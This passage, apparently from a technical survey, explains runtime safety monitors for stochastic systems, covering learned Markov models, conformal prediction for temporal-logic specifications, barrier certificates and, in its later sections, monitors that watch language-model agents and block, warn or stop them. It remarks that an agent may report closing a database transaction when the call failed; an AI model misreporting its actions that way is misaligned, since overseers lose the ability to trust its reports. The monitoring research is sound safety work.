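The error is usually only a few thousandths, which may not matter for the risk over a few steps. But an engineer who needs a stated confidence should use wider intervals, such as those from Hoeffding's inequality. For the same 10,000 departures and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's interval extends 0.016 to each side of the frequency. Intervals that must cover all of a model's transitions at once are even wider.

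### Transitions that the data never show

Suilen and colleagues assume that the graph of possible transitions is known. A transition outside the graph has probability 0, and no data can change that. Every uncertain transition in the graph keeps a lower bound above 0, even if it never occurs. Skurka and colleagues make the same assumption and suggest deriving the possible transitions from domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion.

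The rule is fairly conservative about transitions that the engineer has listed but that never appear in the data. If the robot has left the hall 1,000 times and always gone to the dock, the upper bound on the probability of going to the lift is about 0.005. A move with that probability would have only a 0.7% chance of staying unseen in 1,000 departures. The interval for the move to the dock also limits the combined probability of all unseen moves from the hall to 0.005, however many the engineer lists. Listing doubtful transitions therefore adds little to the estimated risk at each state, but the total can reach about 12% if the system passes through 25 such states and every unseen move leads to a violation.

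This protection depends on the initial strengths. Suilen and colleagues require them to be at least 1, but Skurka and colleagues also allow 0. If the smaller strength is 0 in this example, both bounds for the unseen move drop to 0, which makes the move impossible in the model.

If the monitor sees the full state, a known graph is enough for a verdict on GF dock. The learned intervals help with questions that need more than the graph, such as how likely a jam is in the next ten steps.

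### Missed alarms and false alarms

The learning algorithm needs runs that record the full state, even though the finished monitor reads only outputs. Skurka and colleagues take these runs from a simulator and use the current model to decide where to collect more data. For each test trace, they compute the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow, which are 0.1 and 0.3 in the example with blue and orange. If the average gap between the two is too large, they start new simulations from states that the system may have reached on the traces with wide gaps.

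In a model of two robots, with some state variables withheld from the learning algorithm, this reduced the average error in the risk from 0.075 to 0.047 for the same number of samples. In an airport model, it made little difference (0.012 instead of 0.014).

They compared the interval monitor with two methods that learn to predict risk from outputs, without a model of the system. One is a regression. The other, by Francesca Cairoli and colleagues, trains a neural network and uses conformal prediction, which sets an error margin by checking the network's predictions on separate runs. The ideal monitor in the table knows the true hidden Markov model. "Missed" is the share of unsafe traces without an alarm and "false" is the share of safe traces with one, both averaged over alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. The missed shares are high even for the ideal monitor because the average includes high thresholds,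 where few traces cause an alarm.

| Monitor | Airport, missed | Airport, false | Board game, missed | Board game, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.689 | 0.043 |
| Interval model | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.671 | 0.053 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.866 | 0.063 |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.506 | 0.493 |

The airport model has 1,170 states. The board game is snakes and ladders, again with some state variables withheld. The interval monitor performs close to the ideal one in both cases. Regression does nearly as well at the airport but misses many more violations in the game. The neural network misses the fewest violations, but only because it raises so many alarms. Skurka and colleagues attribute the many alarms to its design, which was meant for systems without random behaviour.

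The advantage of intervals over single probabilities in a hidden Markov model is less clear. In a 1,001-state model of two robots, the single-probability monitor averages 0.761 missed alarms and 0.171 false alarms, almost exactly the ideal values. The interval monitor misses fewer alarms (0.706) but raises more false ones (0.214). The single-probability monitor underestimates the risk on almost half the traces, but mostly by very little, and an operator could compensate by lowering the alarm threshold.

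A lower threshold would not help in parts of the system that the data rarely cover. Skurka and colleagues built a test model with 15 such parts, each harder to reach than the one before. The single-probability monitor rates some very dangerous traces there as nearly safe because it has learned from only a few samples. The interval monitor instead overestimates the risk because its intervals remain wide in these parts.

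In the board game, the interval monitor underestimates the risk on some traces. The convergence proof requires the model to have the same states as the system, which it doesn't when variables are missing. On the two largest airport models, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, none of the methods learned a usable monitor. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare. All their test systems are Markov models with a known graph, so the experiments don't show what happens when an engineer leaves out a transition.

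The interval monitor is also slower. In a robot model with 2,161 states, it takes 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for single probabilities and 0.003 for regression.

Prevent, an older monitor by Reza Babaee and colleagues, also learns a hidden Markov model from traces, but at run time it follows only the most likely sequence of hidden states. Junges and colleagues point out that this doesn't give a cautious estimate. In the aircraft example, such a monitor would place the vehicle in the middle and leave out the 4/13 chance that it is on the right. If the right were the more dangerous position, the monitor would report too low a risk.

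### Does the model still fit the system?

All these risk estimates assume that the system behaves as it did in the records. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks this assumption during the run. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes. At every step, the model gives a probability for each possible next state, and the monitor compares this prediction with the state that occurs.

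One of their scores is the Brier score, which is

Σ (predicted probability of x − 1 if x occurred, or − 0 if it did not)², summed over all states x.

The score ranges from 0 for a certain and correct prediction to 2 for a certain and wrong one. The expected score is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so probabilities that overstate a model's certainty can't improve its expected score.

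Suppose a model predicts that the robot will go from the hall to the dock with probability 0.99 and to the lift with probability 0.01. The score is 0.0002 when the robot goes to the dock and about 1.96 when it goes to the lift. The average score is about 0.02 if the model is right, and about 0.196 if the lift's true probability has risen to 0.1.

The monitor reports the average score so far with an interval around it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals are correct at all steps at once. After t steps, the margin is

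(√(2.13·V·g + 1.76·r²·g²) + 1.33·r·g) / t, where g = 2 ln(π ln V / √6) + ln(2/δ).

Here r is the range of the score, which is 2 for the Brier score, and V is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it. If the monitor scores only departures from the hall, the 95% confidence interval after 1,000 departures runs from about 0.10 to 0.29. This interval excludes 0.02, so the model no longer fits.

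Even a perfect model can have a high score if the system is unpredictable. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5 on every toss. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare two models on the same run. If the interval for the difference between their scores lies entirely below 0, the tested model has predicted better than the reference model.

They tested this comparison on eight Markov chains from the PRISM collection, with two kinds of damaged model. In one, likely moves became unlikely and vice versa. The monitor detected that these models were worse than the true one after 29 to 52 observations on average, depending on the chain. In the other, they added a small random error to each probability. The monitor detected these after 71 to 105 observations on five of the chains but reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three. Each update took about 0.26 milliseconds,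 even with a million possible next states.

The average treats all errors alike, although some matter much more for the specification. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a model with a bottom component from which the system can't reach an unsafe state. The verdict "safe" remains correct if the real system has an additional move within the component, but may be wrong if the system can leave the component. Their weighted monitor can give moves out of the component 20 times the weight of others, and in a simulation it detected the mismatch earlier than the unweighted monitor.

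If the model gives a move probability 0, the first occurrence of that move proves the model wrong. After 10,000 steps, one such move raises the average Brier score by at most 0.0002, which is far too little to notice. A monitor should therefore use a simpler check that reports these moves separately.

The intervals remain valid even if the system's probabilities change or depend on its whole history, but they measure only how well the model has predicted so far. The monitor must also observe the full state, so it can't directly check a hidden Markov model when only outputs are visible. An engineer could have the model predict the next output instead, but a model may predict outputs well and still be wrong about the hidden states that determine the risk.

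### Learning beforehand or during the run

A monitor that learns only from the current run starts with no data and may need hundreds of visits to each state before its verdict is well supported. A model learned from a fleet of 300 robots with 1,000 departures each is based on 300,000 departures before a new robot starts running. A monitor that uses this model can therefore warn of a jam that the new robot has never had. It can also use simulated data on jams that people would not want to cause on a real robot.

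This assumes that the new robot behaves like the others. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* makes a weaker assumption, that the old and new systems are drawn at random from the same population. Suppose the manufacturer draws 459 robots at random, measures how well a fixed policy performs on each, and notes the worst result. With 99% confidence, the policy would do worse than that on at most 1% of the population. The calculation is the same as for the 459 visits that limit the chance of a missed exit to 1%.

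The manufacturer can only estimate each robot's performance from its runs, and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* extends the calculation to allow for this. In one test, a learned policy for a simulated drone had to reach its goal without crashing. The method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of new environments. In a check of 1,000 new environments, the success probability was below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. The guarantee doesn't apply to a redesigned robot or a different building, because these come from another population.

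A learned model can also keep learning during the run. Suilen and colleagues limit the strength of the intervals so that old data gradually lose their influence. With a limit of 100, 100 new departures count as much as everything before them. In their experiment, the probabilities of two actions swapped places after up to 100,000 training runs. Of the methods they compared, only this one found the best policy both before and after the change. However, the limit prevents the intervals from converging to exact values, and the method requires the graph to stay the same.

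A new fault can change the graph. If wear on this robot creates an exit from the hall that is in neither the fleet's records nor the engineer's list, the learned model gives that exit probability 0 until the robot first takes it. A monitor that relies on p_min doesn't need the exit to be listed in advance, provided the exit has existed since the monitor began counting and has a probability of at least p_min.

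## What if the system has continuous states or changes over time?

A monitor that relies on p_min must observe the same states repeatedly. A robot's position, speed and battery charge vary continuously, so it almost never returns to the same state. Every state is then new, no candidate forms, and the verdict stays inconclusive. There is also no p_min, because if the robot's next position can lie anywhere in a region, each exact position has probability zero.

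Slow change causes the same problem even for the four-state robot. If its wheels wear down and the wear affects where it goes, the wear is part of the state. Each time the robot returns to the hall, its wheels are more worn, so it is in a new state.

### Cells instead of states

An engineer can divide the space into finitely many cells and treat each cell as a state. But the probability of moving from one cell to another may have no useful lower bound. Suppose each move takes the robot to a random point in a square one metre wide around its current position. It lands in any particular 10-centimetre cell entirely inside that square with probability 0.01. For 1-centimetre cells the probability is 0.0001, which raises the number of visits needed for a 1% error from 459 to about 46,000. A cell at the edge of the square can overlap it by an arbitrarily small amount, depending on the robot's exact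 position, so no positive lower bound holds for every position.

Dividing the state space into cells also destroys the Markov property. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a point that moves around a circle, each time by 90 degrees plus a random extra of up to 18 degrees. Let cell A be the first quarter of the circle and cell B the rest. A point in B can move to A if it is far enough round. But a point that has just come from A lies between 90 and 198 degrees, so its next move can't take it back to A. The probability of moving from B to A therefore depends on which cell the point was in before B.

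The bound (1 − p_min)ᵏ needs the Markov property because it assumes that each departure has the same chance of being an exit, whatever happened before. If a robot drifts a millimetre towards the lift door on every trip, it may make 459 trips in the same two cells and still be certain to enter the lift later. The cell is an output of a hidden state, so this robot affects the monitor in the same way as the one with the hidden trip counter.

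Banse and colleagues reduce the error by predicting the next cell from the last few cells instead of only the current one. They also bound the difference between the true distribution of the state and their approximation. However, they assume that the system approaches the same long-run distribution from every starting point, which is not true of the separate chain, for example.

### Specifications with a deadline and a margin

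For continuous systems, engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time limits. G[0,10] means "at every moment of the next ten seconds" and F[0,10] means "at some moment of the next ten seconds". STL also gives each formula a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it:

| Formula | Robustness |
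|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | the value of h(x) |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ in the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ in the interval |

Suppose the robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from people for the next ten seconds. If the closest it gets is 64 centimetres, the robustness is 14, and if the closest it gets is 45, the robustness is −5. A positive value means the run satisfies the formula.

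If every interval in a formula is bounded, a finite trace is enough to decide the formula. For example, G[0,3600] F[0,300] dock requires that, throughout the next hour, the robot is never more than five minutes from its next docking. The answer is known after 3,900 seconds. As with any deadline, the monitor needs no p_min, but the answer doesn't settle whether GF dock holds.

### Conformal prediction step by step

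The monitor still has to give a verdict before the deadline. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) predict the rest of the run and use earlier runs to measure how reliable such predictions are. They don't assume that the system is Markov or that the predictor is accurate.

They split the recorded runs into two groups. On the first group they train a trajectory predictor, usually a neural network, which takes a run up to time t and predicts how it continues. They then apply the predictor to each run in the second group, the calibration runs, and subtract the actual robustness from the predicted one. A positive error means that the predictor was too optimistic. Here are nine calibration runs of the robot, in order of error, with distances in centimetres:

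| Predicted closest distance | Actual closest distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92 | −12 |
| 65 | 72 | −7 |
| 90 | 94 | −4 |
| 58 | 59 | −1 |
| 77 | 75 | 2 |
| 84 | 79 | 5 |
| 70 | 61 | 9 |
| 88 | 74 | 14 |
| 82 | 52 | 30 |

For k calibration runs and a permitted error probability δ, the monitor takes the p-th smallest error as its margin C, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With k = 9 and δ = 0.2, p is 8 and C is 14. If the predicted minimum distance for the current run is 71 centimetres, the predicted robustness is 21 and the lower bound is 21 − 14 = 7. The monitor certifies the run because the bound is positive. If the predicted minimum distance were 60 centimetres, the bound would be −4 and the monitor could not certify the run.

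This holds if the current run comes from the same source as the nine calibration runs, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are sorted. It is therefore among the eight smallest with probability at least 0.8, in which case it is no larger than C. For δ = 0.05, p would be 10, but there are only nine calibration errors, so C is infinite and the bound is useless. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration runs, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

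### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over all runs and all possible sets of calibration runs. Suppose one run in five passes through a crowded lobby, where the predictor is always far too optimistic. The bound can then fail on every lobby run and still meet its guarantee.

Lindemann and colleagues state that if the predicted robustness exceeds C, the run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ. They add that this probability is unconditional. Their proof shows that at most a share δ of all runs receive a certificate and then violate the formula. If the monitor certifies only a quarter of the runs and δ is 0.2, up to 80% of the certified runs could violate the formula.

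The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, but this matters less with many runs because the coverage of a particular set is usually closer to the target. With nine runs and a target of 80%, the coverage typically differs from the target by about 12 percentage points. With the 5,680 runs in Lindemann and colleagues' aircraft test and a target of 95%, the typical difference is 0.3 points.

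In that test, the monitor had to predict whether a simulated F-16 would stay above an altitude of 750 for the next two seconds. The error was within the margin on 96 of 100 test runs, and every certified run satisfied the formula. Another test used two neural-network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane, with 200 calibration runs for each. For both controllers, the error was within the margin on 95 of 100 test runs. One certified run left the permitted zone.

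With a single margin for the whole formula, the operator can't see what is likely to go wrong. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also describe an indirect method, which puts a margin around every predicted state and calculates the worst robustness within these margins. This can show which condition is at risk and when. But the method divides δ among the time steps, so the aircraft test, with 200 steps and δ = 0.05, needs at least 3,999 calibration runs. They didn't try the indirect method on the car.

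Both methods give a bound at one time t chosen in advance. An operator who checks a new bound at every step has the same problem as one who repeatedly checks the confidence score. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that holds for all times in an episode at once from a weaker one for a single, randomly drawn time.

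Their monitor uses camera images to check the recent past rather than the future, so the uncertainty comes from estimating distances and speeds from pixels. One calibration covers every formula that combines a fixed list of basic temporal statements with "and" and "or". This works because "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger, and neither operation can increase the maximum error. If every basic value is off by at most 14, so is the value of any combination. On Waymo driving data, the coverage reached the guaranteed level.

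### When the deployed system differs from the recorded one

The argument about the ten places requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs of an unchanged system meet this requirement, but runs of a robot that wears out don't, nor do nine runs in a simulator followed by one in a real building.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) allows for a limited change by assuming a known bound ε on the distance between the old and new distributions of runs. For the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, the correction amounts to replacing δ with δ − ε. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the robot's monitor must use the ninth error instead of the eighth. C then rises from 14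 to 30 and the lower bound falls from 7 to −9, so the monitor can no longer issue the certificate. If ε is at least δ, no finite margin is enough, however many calibration runs there are.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm by shifting the starting position of the box it had to move by one centimetre in each of two directions. To set ε, they compared 800 runs from before the shift with 800 from after it and obtained values between about 0.05 and 0.08. An operator who has just deployed a system doesn't have runs from after the shift. They suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter, as control engineers do with similar bounds, but it then has the same weakness as an assumed p_min.

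*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to trigger a safety override whenever the worst-case robustness becomes negative. If some data from the new setting exist, one can instead give more weight to the old runs that resemble that setting. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes these weights with an estimated likelihood ratio, but uses them to learn formulas from data rather than for monitoring.

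### Betting against a safety certificate

A monitor can also test, while the system runs, whether an earlier guarantee still holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a kind of guarantee that covers continuous states and has no deadline.

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a non-negative number. The number is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state its expected value after the next step is no higher than its current value. If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B at the start. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a number x becomes (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x(1 − x²) at each step, with ξ drawn evenly between −1 and 1, and x is safe between −1 and 1. For B(x) = x², the expected next value is x²(1 − x²)², which is never above x². A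 run that starts at x = 0.4 therefore stays safe forever with probability at least 0.84. (It is in fact certain to stay safe, since one step can't take x beyond 0.77.)

For complicated systems, engineers train the certificate B as a neural network on sampled data, so the condition on its expected value may be false in some states or become false when the system changes. A single observed step can't show that the condition is false, because B may rise by chance even when the certificate is valid.

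Cao and colleagues' monitor tests the certificate by betting against it. It starts with a capital of 1 and, before each step, chooses a stake λ using only the observations so far. If B then changes by d, the monitor multiplies its capital by 1 + λd. The stake may not exceed 1/B, so the capital can't become negative. For example, if B goes from 0.10 to 0.12, 0.15 and then 0.14 with a constant stake of 5, the factors are 1.10, 1.15 and 0.95, and the capital ends at about 1.20.

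If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so the capital can't grow on average, however the stakes are chosen. Statisticians call such a process an e-process. The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens with a valid certificate is at most α. Unlike the confidence score's guarantee, this bound holds no matter how often the operator checks the capital, because the claim under test was fixed before the run. The monitor doesn't need calibration runs or recurring states, but it must evaluate B at every step, so it needs the values of all the state variables B uses.

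The choice of stakes affects only how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate. A stake of 1/B at every step makes the capital equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm then goes off only when B reaches 2, twice the level that marks unsafe states. Cao and colleagues' adaptive rule sets a larger stake when B has recently been rising steadily and a stake of zero when it has been falling. The rule gives older steps progressively less weight, since an early fall would otherwise hide a later rise.

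They tested both rules at α = 5% on 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. With valid certificates, the alarm rate stayed below 5% for every starting state. For two systems with invalid certificates, the table gives the share of starting states from which more than 5% of runs caused an alarm.

| System | Stake of 1/B | Adaptive stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with an extra push from step 100 | 18.1% | 82.1% |
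| Oscillator with a badly trained certificate | 24.0% | 79.0% |

An alarm means that the certificate has lost its support, but the system may still be safe. Nearly half of the first oscillator's runs set off the alarm, and none became unsafe. A run without alarms doesn't prove that the certificate is valid, because it tests the certificate only in the states it visits. With the badly trained certificate, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold.

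### The test on a vision-language-action policy

Cao and colleagues also monitored π0.5, a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. In a simulator, the arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a bottle on a rack, and a run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. They trained one barrier for each task on 20 fault-free runs and then introduced six faults, such as rotating the policy's commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes.

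The stop reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left the box from 83 to 19 out of 180. None of the 30 fault-free runs caused an alarm. Many of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up. The stop didn't help the arm complete its task, which it did on 10 faulty runs with the stop and 12 without it. When Cao and colleagues used a few monitored runs to correct the policy's commands, 101 runs completed the task and one was unsafe.

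The result of 19 has a weaker guarantee than the nominal α of 10% because, to catch faults early, this test used a threshold that starts lower and rises during the run. This raises the bound on false alarms over the 300 steps to 0.1 × e^(299/300), or about 27%. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, so the true rate is probably lower, but it could still be nearly 10%. With the constant threshold, for which the 10% bound holds, the arm left the box on 40 runs, which is still less than half of 83.

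The barrier's inputs were 134 exact physical quantities from the simulator, such as joint positions and object locations. A real arm would have to estimate many of these from its sensors, and the experiment doesn't show how estimation errors would affect the alarms. The guarantee also applies to each run separately, so an operator who wants to limit false alarms over many runs must divide α among them.

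### When the dynamics or the sensor noise are known

If the engineer knows the system's equations and the distribution of its random disturbances, the monitor can update a safety probability instead of testing a fixed one. In *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, Feng, An and Xu consider observations that show only that the state is in some region at certain times. They calculate an upper bound p on the probability that the run produces these observations and becomes unsafe, and a lower bound q on the probability that it produces them. Given the observations, the run stays safe with probability at least 1 − p/q. For p = 0.03 and q = 0.2, this is 0.85.

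The slow part of the calculation is done before the run, and updates took at most six seconds in tests. After five observations, the guaranteed probability had risen from 0.50 to 0.96 on one benchmark and fallen from 0.70 to 0.12 on another. This bound also drops when p and q become less precise, so a fall doesn't always mean more danger.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026) present *SENTIL*, a tool for a different kind of uncertainty, where the sensors are noisy but the engineer has records of their errors. It checks requirements such as "with probability at least 0.99, the distance stays above the minimum for the next ten seconds". SENTIL fits a noise model to pairs of true and measured values, uses it to generate many possible true signals from the current readings, and computes the robustness of each. It estimates the probability of satisfaction as the share of signals with positive robustness,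 and reports a confidence interval. On signals with 100,000 samples, it computed robustness 35 to 63 times as fast as RTAMT, an established STL monitor.

If 990 of 1,000 generated signals satisfy the formula, the 95% interval runs from 0.982 to 0.995, so we can't tell whether the requirement of 0.99 holds. More samples would narrow the interval, but they can't correct a noise model fitted before the sensor began to age.

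## How are these monitors used on autonomous and AI-driven systems?

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly chooses a software tool to call and reads the result, until it decides that its task is done. Suppose such an agent maintains a warehouse's stock records. To change several records together, it opens a database transaction, makes the changes, and then either closes the transaction, which makes them permanent, or rolls it back, which undoes them. Because an open transaction can lock the records against everyone else, the owner requires the agent to eventually close or roll back every transaction it opens.

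### Designing a monitor for the agent

The monitor needs a log of every time a transaction is opened, closed or rolled back, with the transaction's number and whether the call succeeded. The log must also include the final "done" call that ends a task. It should come from the database, because an agent may report that it closed a transaction when the call failed. Other requirements need more interpretation. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks agents against European data-protection law, under which a reply that repeats a customer's stored address is a disclosure, so its monitor must first turn free text into typed events.

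The specification has to distinguish between transactions. The simple formula G(open → F ended), where "ended" means closed or rolled back, does not. If the agent opens transactions 1 and 2 and ends only the second, the formula holds although the first stays open. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a first-order temporal logic, in which a formula can refer to individual transactions. LTL is enough if the logger keeps the open transactions in a queue and marks a step as *progress* when no transaction is open or the oldest one has just ended. Every transaction ends if and only if progress occurs infinitely often. If transaction 7 never ended, for example, progress would stop once all the older ones had ended, because 7 would remain the oldest forever. The specification is therefore GF progress, which has the same form as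 GF dock.

If the agent finishes its task, a finite trace is enough to decide whether it met its specification. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks temporal rules on finite sequences of tool calls, and *MENTOR* (2026) blocks the "done" call while the agent still has unmet obligations. Blocking keeps the stock agent from finishing with a transaction open, but the agent may still run forever without closing it.

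The next step is to define the states. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds them from yes-or-no facts, so n facts give at most 2ⁿ states. Suppose the database allows one open transaction at a time. Two facts, whether a transaction is open and whether the last call failed, then give four states. An agent that repeatedly fails to close a transaction and then rereads the error message alternates between "open, last call failed" and "open, last call succeeded". These two states form a bad candidate because neither counts as progress.

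With p_min = 0.01, the agent must leave each state 459 times for the monitor to reach a confidence score of 100. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives the length of an agent's task as tens to hundreds of steps. In 100 steps, the agent leaves each of the two states about 50 times, which gives a score of only 1.7. A confidence score is therefore of little use within one task and better suited to an agent that runs as a service for weeks.

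The owner can combine several monitors:

| Question | Monitor | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Is a transaction open at the "done" call? | three-valued | block the call |
| Has a transaction been open for 50 calls? | three-valued, with a counter | roll the transaction back |
| Is it likely to reach 50 calls? | learned Markov chain | warn the agent |
| Is the agent stuck for good? | candidate and p_min | stop the agent and call an operator |

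The rollback after 50 calls limits the damage and also ends the transaction. If the database always carries out the rollback, every run satisfies the specification, whatever the agent does and whatever p_min is. But the monitor also aborts slow transactions that the agent would have closed.

When the monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) detects a violation, it pauses the agent, rolls back its actions or alerts a person. Each inconclusive verdict increments a watchdog counter. The review *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards like these without connecting them to requirements, simulations and audit records.

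### Predicting violations by language-model agents

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built ProbGuard, a monitor for the kind of question in the table's third row. They learn a Markov chain from recorded runs, and the monitor uses it to calculate at each step the probability that the agent will stay safe. The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. In one example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor adds the rule, the current state and the evidence to the agent's prompt as a warning.

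If the records contain n departures from a state, c of them by a particular move, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimate the move's probability as

(c + 1)/(n + k),

where k is the number of moves from that state that their rules allow. The added 1 keeps a possible but unseen move from getting probability 0. This makes sense for short-term risk, but it decides the question of GF progress in advance. If the rules allow the stuck stock agent to roll back, the learned chain gives that move a positive probability even if no agent has ever made it, so no agent can be stuck for good. Without the added 1, the same move would be impossible.

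The monitor was tested on simulated household tasks with an agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini, and each chain was learned from 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
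| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents 94% of the unsafe runs but also loses 82% of the completed tasks. At θ = 0.5, warning the agent prevents more unsafe runs and loses fewer completed tasks than stopping it, although the warning's effect depends on how the agent responds. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the calculated probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones, so with 30 runs the thresholds have no such guarantee.

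*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies office tasks in which harmless steps add up to a violation. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary to an outsider. The monitor's state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Dhodapkar and Pishori reduce the 60 combinations to five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and learn a separate chain for each of four types of task. On 72 test runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, the monitor raised an alarm on 94.7% of violating runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

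The type of task may explain most of this result. These are the figures for all 357 recorded runs:

| Type of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that raised an alarm on every task of the first two types and no others would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor's rates are almost the same, so its chains may add little to knowing the task type except the timing of the alarm. The labels are also coarse, since an email sent after the agent has read sensitive data can count as a violation even if the agent removed that data from the text.

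Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent eventually violates safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from their model, in which the risk level never falls and no state represents a finished task. From the "critical" level, the chain moves to "violated" with probability 0.07 at each step, so it eventually gets there. If the agent also finished its task with probability 0.10 at each step, the chance of a violation from "critical" would be 0.07/0.17, or about 41%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses chains like this, with separate end states for success and failure.

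### A self-driving system

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. One traffic rule requires the car to start within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. An automaton counts down the ten seconds and moves to a violation state if the car has not started. The product chain gives the probability of ever reaching that state.

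They tested seven simulated scenarios that ended in violations and measured false alarms on separate safe runs:

| θ | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The warning of almost 39 seconds comes from a setting with a false-alarm rate of 100%. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every drive would give even longer warnings. At θ = 0.3 there are no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings come less than a second before the violation. Each calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would arrive too late.

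### Deadlines for generated images

In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) monitor the sequence of images that a generator produces for all its users. They begin with requirements of the same form as GF dock, such as "images of business leaders show women infinitely often". For enforcement, they set a limit β and require each group to appear at least once in every β relevant images. A counter for each group starts at β, falls by one with each relevant image and returns to β when the group appears.

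The paper's example has four demographic groups and a β of 50. If the first 47 business leaders all belong to one group, the counters for the other three groups stand at 3. The monitor then adds an instruction to each of the next three prompts so that each missing group appears in time. This assumes that the generator follows the instruction and a second model classifies the images correctly.

They tested ChatGPT 4.0 with the image generator DALL·E 3, and the Chinese model GLM-4, on sequences of at least 40 images. For men and women among "successful business leaders", the smallest limit that the sequences met was about 5. For "poor person", it was between 13 and 20, because women appeared less often. They illustrate the enforcement with a more varied sequence of images from GLM-4 but don't report how often the limits held.

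Even a sequence that meets its limits can be very uneven. With four groups and β = 50, one group can make up 94% of the images. A regulator who cares about each group's share needs the estimates of averages described for the bank.

The enforcement procedure can also fail if the groups have different limits. It intervenes when k counters all equal k. Suppose the limits are 10, 6, 6 and 5, and the first four images all show the first group. The counters are then at 10, 2, 2 and 1. The procedure finds two counters at 2 and requests one of those groups, so the fourth group misses its limit. The monitor could avoid this by intervening as soon as k counters are at most k and requesting the group with the smallest counter.

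### Tests of the confidence score

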